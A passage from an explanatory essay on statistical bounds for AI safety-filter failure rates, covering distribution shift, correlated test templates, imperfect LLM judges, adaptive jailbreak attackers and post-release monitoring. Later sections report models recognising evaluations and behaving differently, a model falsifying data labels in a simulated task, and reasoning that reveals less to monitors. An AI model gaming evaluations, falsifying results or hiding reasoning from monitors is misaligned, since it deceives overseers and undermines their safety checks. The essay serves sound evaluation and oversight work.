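deployment failure rate ≤ (1 − ε)·B + ε

A test of 3,000 requests with no failures gives B = 0.10%. With ε = 1%, the bound for deployment is about 1.1%, eleven times as high. More test requests of the old kinds would barely lower it, because the missing kind alone contributes one percentage point. If the developer adds 100 requests of the new kind and the filter blocks them all, the bound falls to about 0.16%, with the failure level δ split between the two sets.

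The developer has to know ε. This is feasible if the new kind of input is easy to recognise in the traffic, as a new language would be, but not if it is a trick that nobody has thought of yet.

### Reweighting the test requests

If the test contains every kind of request but in the wrong proportions, *importance weighting* can correct for it. Each request x gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in deployment and q(x) its probability in the test. Then

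deployment failure rate = average of w(x) · loss(x) over the test distribution

This is importance sampling again, with the test distribution as the proposal. It assumes that the filter is equally likely to miss a given request in both settings.

Suppose Welsh makes up 1% of the test requests but 20% of the harmful requests in deployment. Each Welsh request gets a weight of 20, and every other request about 0.81. If the model has no failures on 3,000 test requests, its failure rate on the test distribution is at most 0.10%. All of those failures could be in Welsh, which would make the miss rate on Welsh requests 10%. Since Welsh makes up a fifth of the harmful requests in deployment, the bound on the deployment failure rate is 2.0%. In general, if no weight exceeds b, a test with no failures gives a deployment bound b times the bound for the test distribution.

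Kinds of request that are much rarer in the test than in deployment therefore have large weights, and a kind that is absent from the test has an infinite weight. The weighted loss then has no upper limit, which brings back the problems of heavy tails. The developer can cap the weights, but must then add the share of deployment traffic that the cap removes to the bound, as with ε.

The developer also has to know the weights. For a few languages, the developer can find them by counting requests, but nobody knows the probability of a free-text request in either the test or deployment. One can train a classifier to tell test requests from deployed ones and turn its scores into weights, but the 95% confidence doesn't cover errors in those weights. Training the classifier also requires a sample of harmful requests from deployment, and a developer who has enough of those should test the filter on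 them directly.

### Test cases written from shared templates

People often write test prompts by filling in templates, so results from the same template are correlated, as are results for rewordings of one jailbreak. The usual correction is the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. The effective sample size is the number of requests divided by the design effect. If the 3,000 requests come from 120 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The test is then equivalent to about 880 independent requests, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.34% instead of 0.10%.

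In real test sets, clusters of related questions can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results within a rule had an average correlation of 0.90 across 30 models. The effective sample size was about 130, one-fortieth of the number of questions, and the benchmark could not distinguish between the three leading models. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found signs of clustering in every benchmark it examined, including HarmBench.

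The figure of 0.34% is only an approximation, and it depends on ρ, a correlation that can't be estimated from a test with no failures because the results don't vary. The clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for grouped questions have the same weakness, because they are zero when there are no failures.

To get a valid bound, the developer can treat the template as the unit and count it as failed if the filter misses any of its 25 versions. With no failures in 120 independently drawn templates, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 2.5%, however correlated the versions of each template are. With no failures in 3,000 unrelated requests, the bound would be 25 times lower, but writing those requests is more work than writing 120 templates.

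Repeated runs cause similar confusion in published results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites a model card in which Anthropic reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Users receive one response at a time, but the card doesn't give enough information to work out the failure rate per response.

### Judges that miss failures

Suppose the developer now counts a failure only if the chatbot behind the filter gives a harmful answer, and has another language model judge the 3,000 answers. The judge flags none, which bounds the rate of *flagged* failures at 0.10%. If the judge catches 80% of real failures, the bound on the true failure rate is 0.10% / 0.8 = 0.125%.

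That requires knowing the judge's 80% catch rate exactly. If that figure comes from a check in which the judge caught 16 of 20 known failures, the true rate could be as low as 56%. Splitting δ between this estimate and the test gives a bound of 0.22%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise builds intervals that allow for uncertainty in both the test data and the data used to calibrate the judge.

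Judges also flag harmless answers. If the judge flags a share s of real failures and a share f of harmless answers, a true failure rate R produces flags at the rate

f + (s − f)·R

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to convert a limit on true failures into a limit on flags. With s = 80% and f = 0.5%, a 1% limit on true failures becomes a limit of about 1.3% on flags. Overestimating f makes the filter look safer than it is. Setting f to zero is always safe for an upper bound, but a good filter may then fail the test because its false alarms are counted as true failures.

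A good system produces few failures on which to calibrate the judge, so the developer may have to use failures from a weaker system, which may be easier to detect. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) improves its estimates by allowing the judge's error rates to differ between subgroups. A judge that catches 80% of failures overall might catch 95% of those involving violent threats but only 30% of those involving chemistry, so its overall catch rate changes with the mix of failures.

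Correction is still needed when the judge and humans agree closely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that, for most agreement measures on rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels contain errors, the estimated catch rate measures only agreement with the labellers.

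Using the same model for a judge and the system it judges is a particular worry. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the rate of joint failure. The second agent wasn't a judge, but a shared blind spot would do the most damage if it were.

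### Attackers who retry and adapt

A failure rate per request understates the chance that a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 40 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan tested the model on 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 8.5% would correspond to 0.6% per attempt.

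Real attempts to jailbreak a model are neither independent nor identically distributed. If some goals are impossible to achieve however often the attacker tries, a calculation that assumes independence overstates the chance that repeated attempts eventually succeed. But attackers also learn from each refusal, which can make the same calculation understate that chance. The mix of attempts also changes after release, because once a filter blocks a popular jailbreak, people stop sending it and look for another.

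*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that when attackers adapt, the unit of testing should be a whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. If 59 independent campaigns all fail, the chance that a similar campaign succeeds is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 2,995 such campaigns, each of which might occupy an expert for days.

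Weak attackers can easily fail to break an unsafe model, so the paper suggests also running the procedure on a model known to be unsafe. If the procedure breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time, a single campaign that fails to break the tested model reduces the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds by less than a factor of eight.

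### Updates

Changing the model or adding a search tool, like rewording the prompt, creates a different system that needs its own certificate. A model's name doesn't identify its version. OpenAI, for example, notes that its comparison figures for previously launched models may reflect later versions than the ones it launched.

Bounding how often the old and new versions disagree, as Bazinet and colleagues did for rounded models, doesn't save any labelling here, because that bound also requires fresh harmful requests. A company that updates its filter weekly therefore needs a steady supply of labelled requests, or most versions it runs will have no certificate.

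### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users. It may also behave worse if it infers that its actions have no real consequences. Importance weighting can't correct for this, because the same request then has different failure rates in testing and deployment.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. They measured how often a model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, counting ties as half. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and each company's newest model outscored its older ones. Because the models were asked directly, the results don't show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

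Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning expressed unprompted awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at its highest reasoning effort, according to OpenAI. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on that rate is about 0.26%, so sampling error is small. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model had shown awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

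If a model behaves well on 41.1% of the test cases only because it recognises them, those cases provide no evidence about deployment. In the worst case, the model would fail on all similar requests in deployment, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises above 41%.

The real effect may be far smaller. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. In one study, inserting or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, by Knecht and colleagues, it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. But a model's written output may not show all of its evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied distinguished internally between evaluation and deployment. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined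 to assess a leading model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Developers can make a test more like deployment by building it from real traffic. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and had Astra produce the final turn of each. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for the previous model. Astra voiced test awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, much less than in Apollo's tests but more than the 0.76% in the original traffic. The tasks came from employees, so OpenAI doesn't treat the rates as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

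Another remedy is to change the model's internal activations so that it acts as if deployed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which this worked on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the certificate would apply to the altered model.

### Monitoring after release

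Since no test can anticipate every change, developers can keep measuring the failure rate after release. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives a method that raises an alarm only when performance gets significantly worse, and ignores harmless changes in the traffic. It compares two bounds:

1. From the original test, the developer computes an upper bound on the failure rate.
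2. From labelled deployment cases, the developer computes a lower bound on the failure rate so far, and updates it as labels arrive.
3. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, the system raises an alarm.

The second bound is a confidence sequence, so the developer can check it continuously without raising the overall chance of a false alarm above δ.

The method tracks the average risk over the whole period since monitoring began, which *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) calls the running test risk. A long good record therefore delays the alarm. Suppose the filter misses 0.5% of the first 10,000 labelled harmful requests, and then a new jailbreak raises the miss rate to 5%. The running average passes 1% only after another 1,250 labelled harmful requests, and the lower bound passes it later still. Restarting the average each month lets the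 alarm sound sooner, but each restart needs its own share of δ.

Getting labels is the harder problem. The method works even if only some cases are labelled and the labels arrive late, but the labels must be correct. A lender gets them automatically when borrowers default. Nobody reports the harmful requests that a filter let through, so people have to search for them. If 0.1% of all requests are harmful and the filter misses 1% of those, finding ten misses by random sampling means labelling about a million of the requests it let through.

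An automated monitor is cheaper, but it has to catch a stable share of failures. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, in part by reading the model's reasoning. It also found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. A drop in flags from one model to the next could therefore mean that the newer model fails less often or that the monitor catches a smaller share of its failures. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) studies methods that use no labels. These methods also need a substitute for the missing information, and any guarantee depends on how well that substitute tracks real failures.

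### A certificate for regulators

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage process. In the first stage, the authority that sets the acceptable failure rate also defines the range of input variations that the system must handle, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. In the second, the developer uses two existing statistical tools to check whether the system stays within that failure rate.

The first tool, RoMA, creates many random variations of one input that the system classifies correctly. For each variation, it records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these scores fit a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a variation would cause a failure. The second tool, gRoMA, averages RoMA's results over many inputs and adds a Hoeffding margin.

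The first stage of the proposal is stronger than the second. Levy and Perl are right that an authority should publicly decide how many failures society should accept before anyone runs the test, because that is a political question. The second stage has several statistical problems.

- **The bell curve.** A failure rate of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean. A sample of ordinary size contains nothing that far out, so a good fit in the middle is no evidence about the tail. Hoeffding's inequality covers the choice of inputs, but not errors in the curve fitted to each one.
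- **The sample size.** Levy and Perl propose certifying one failure in a billion at 99% confidence with Hoeffding's inequality. That takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs. The Clopper-Pearson bound would need 4.6 billion without a failure.
- **The unit.** Their limit for an automatic braking system is one failure in a billion *hours*, while the tools measure failures per image. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 108,000.
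- **The starting inputs.** The tools begin only from images that the system already classifies correctly. A system that overlooks every tenth pedestrian in clear conditions could still pass.
- **Changing the range afterwards.** If the scores don't fit a bell curve, the developer may narrow the range of variations until they do. That is selection on the test data, although the proposal requires the developer to flag the parts left uncertified.

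Levy and Perl cite comparisons with exact calculations to support RoMA. Its estimates were within one percentage point on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and within 0.17 points on a language model with random typing errors, even though that model's scores failed the bell-curve test. This accuracy would be useful for a limit of 5%, but an error of 0.17 points is 1.7 million times the proposed limit. The braking example is a proof of concept and includes no measured failure rate.

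The proposal deals with some of the differences between test and deployment better than others.

| Difference | Treatment in the proposal |
|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Outside the certificate; a monitor on the running system should detect them and switch to a safe fallback |
| Different proportions | Weights for how often each condition occurs, which someone has to estimate |
| Related test cases | Variations of one image count as one unit; related images remain a problem |
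| Judge error | Not covered |
| Attackers | Excluded |
| Updates | New certificate after any material change |
| Test recognition | Not covered |

A regulator could keep the first stage and replace the second with a Clopper-Pearson test on fresh cases from the intended use. This test would not rely on a bell curve, and it would count errors on ordinary inputs. Neither it nor the original could certify a failure rate of one in a billion at any realistic sample size.

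Levy and Perl want their certificate to serve as evidence that a high-risk system meets the EU AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness. When they wrote, those requirements were due to take effect in 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
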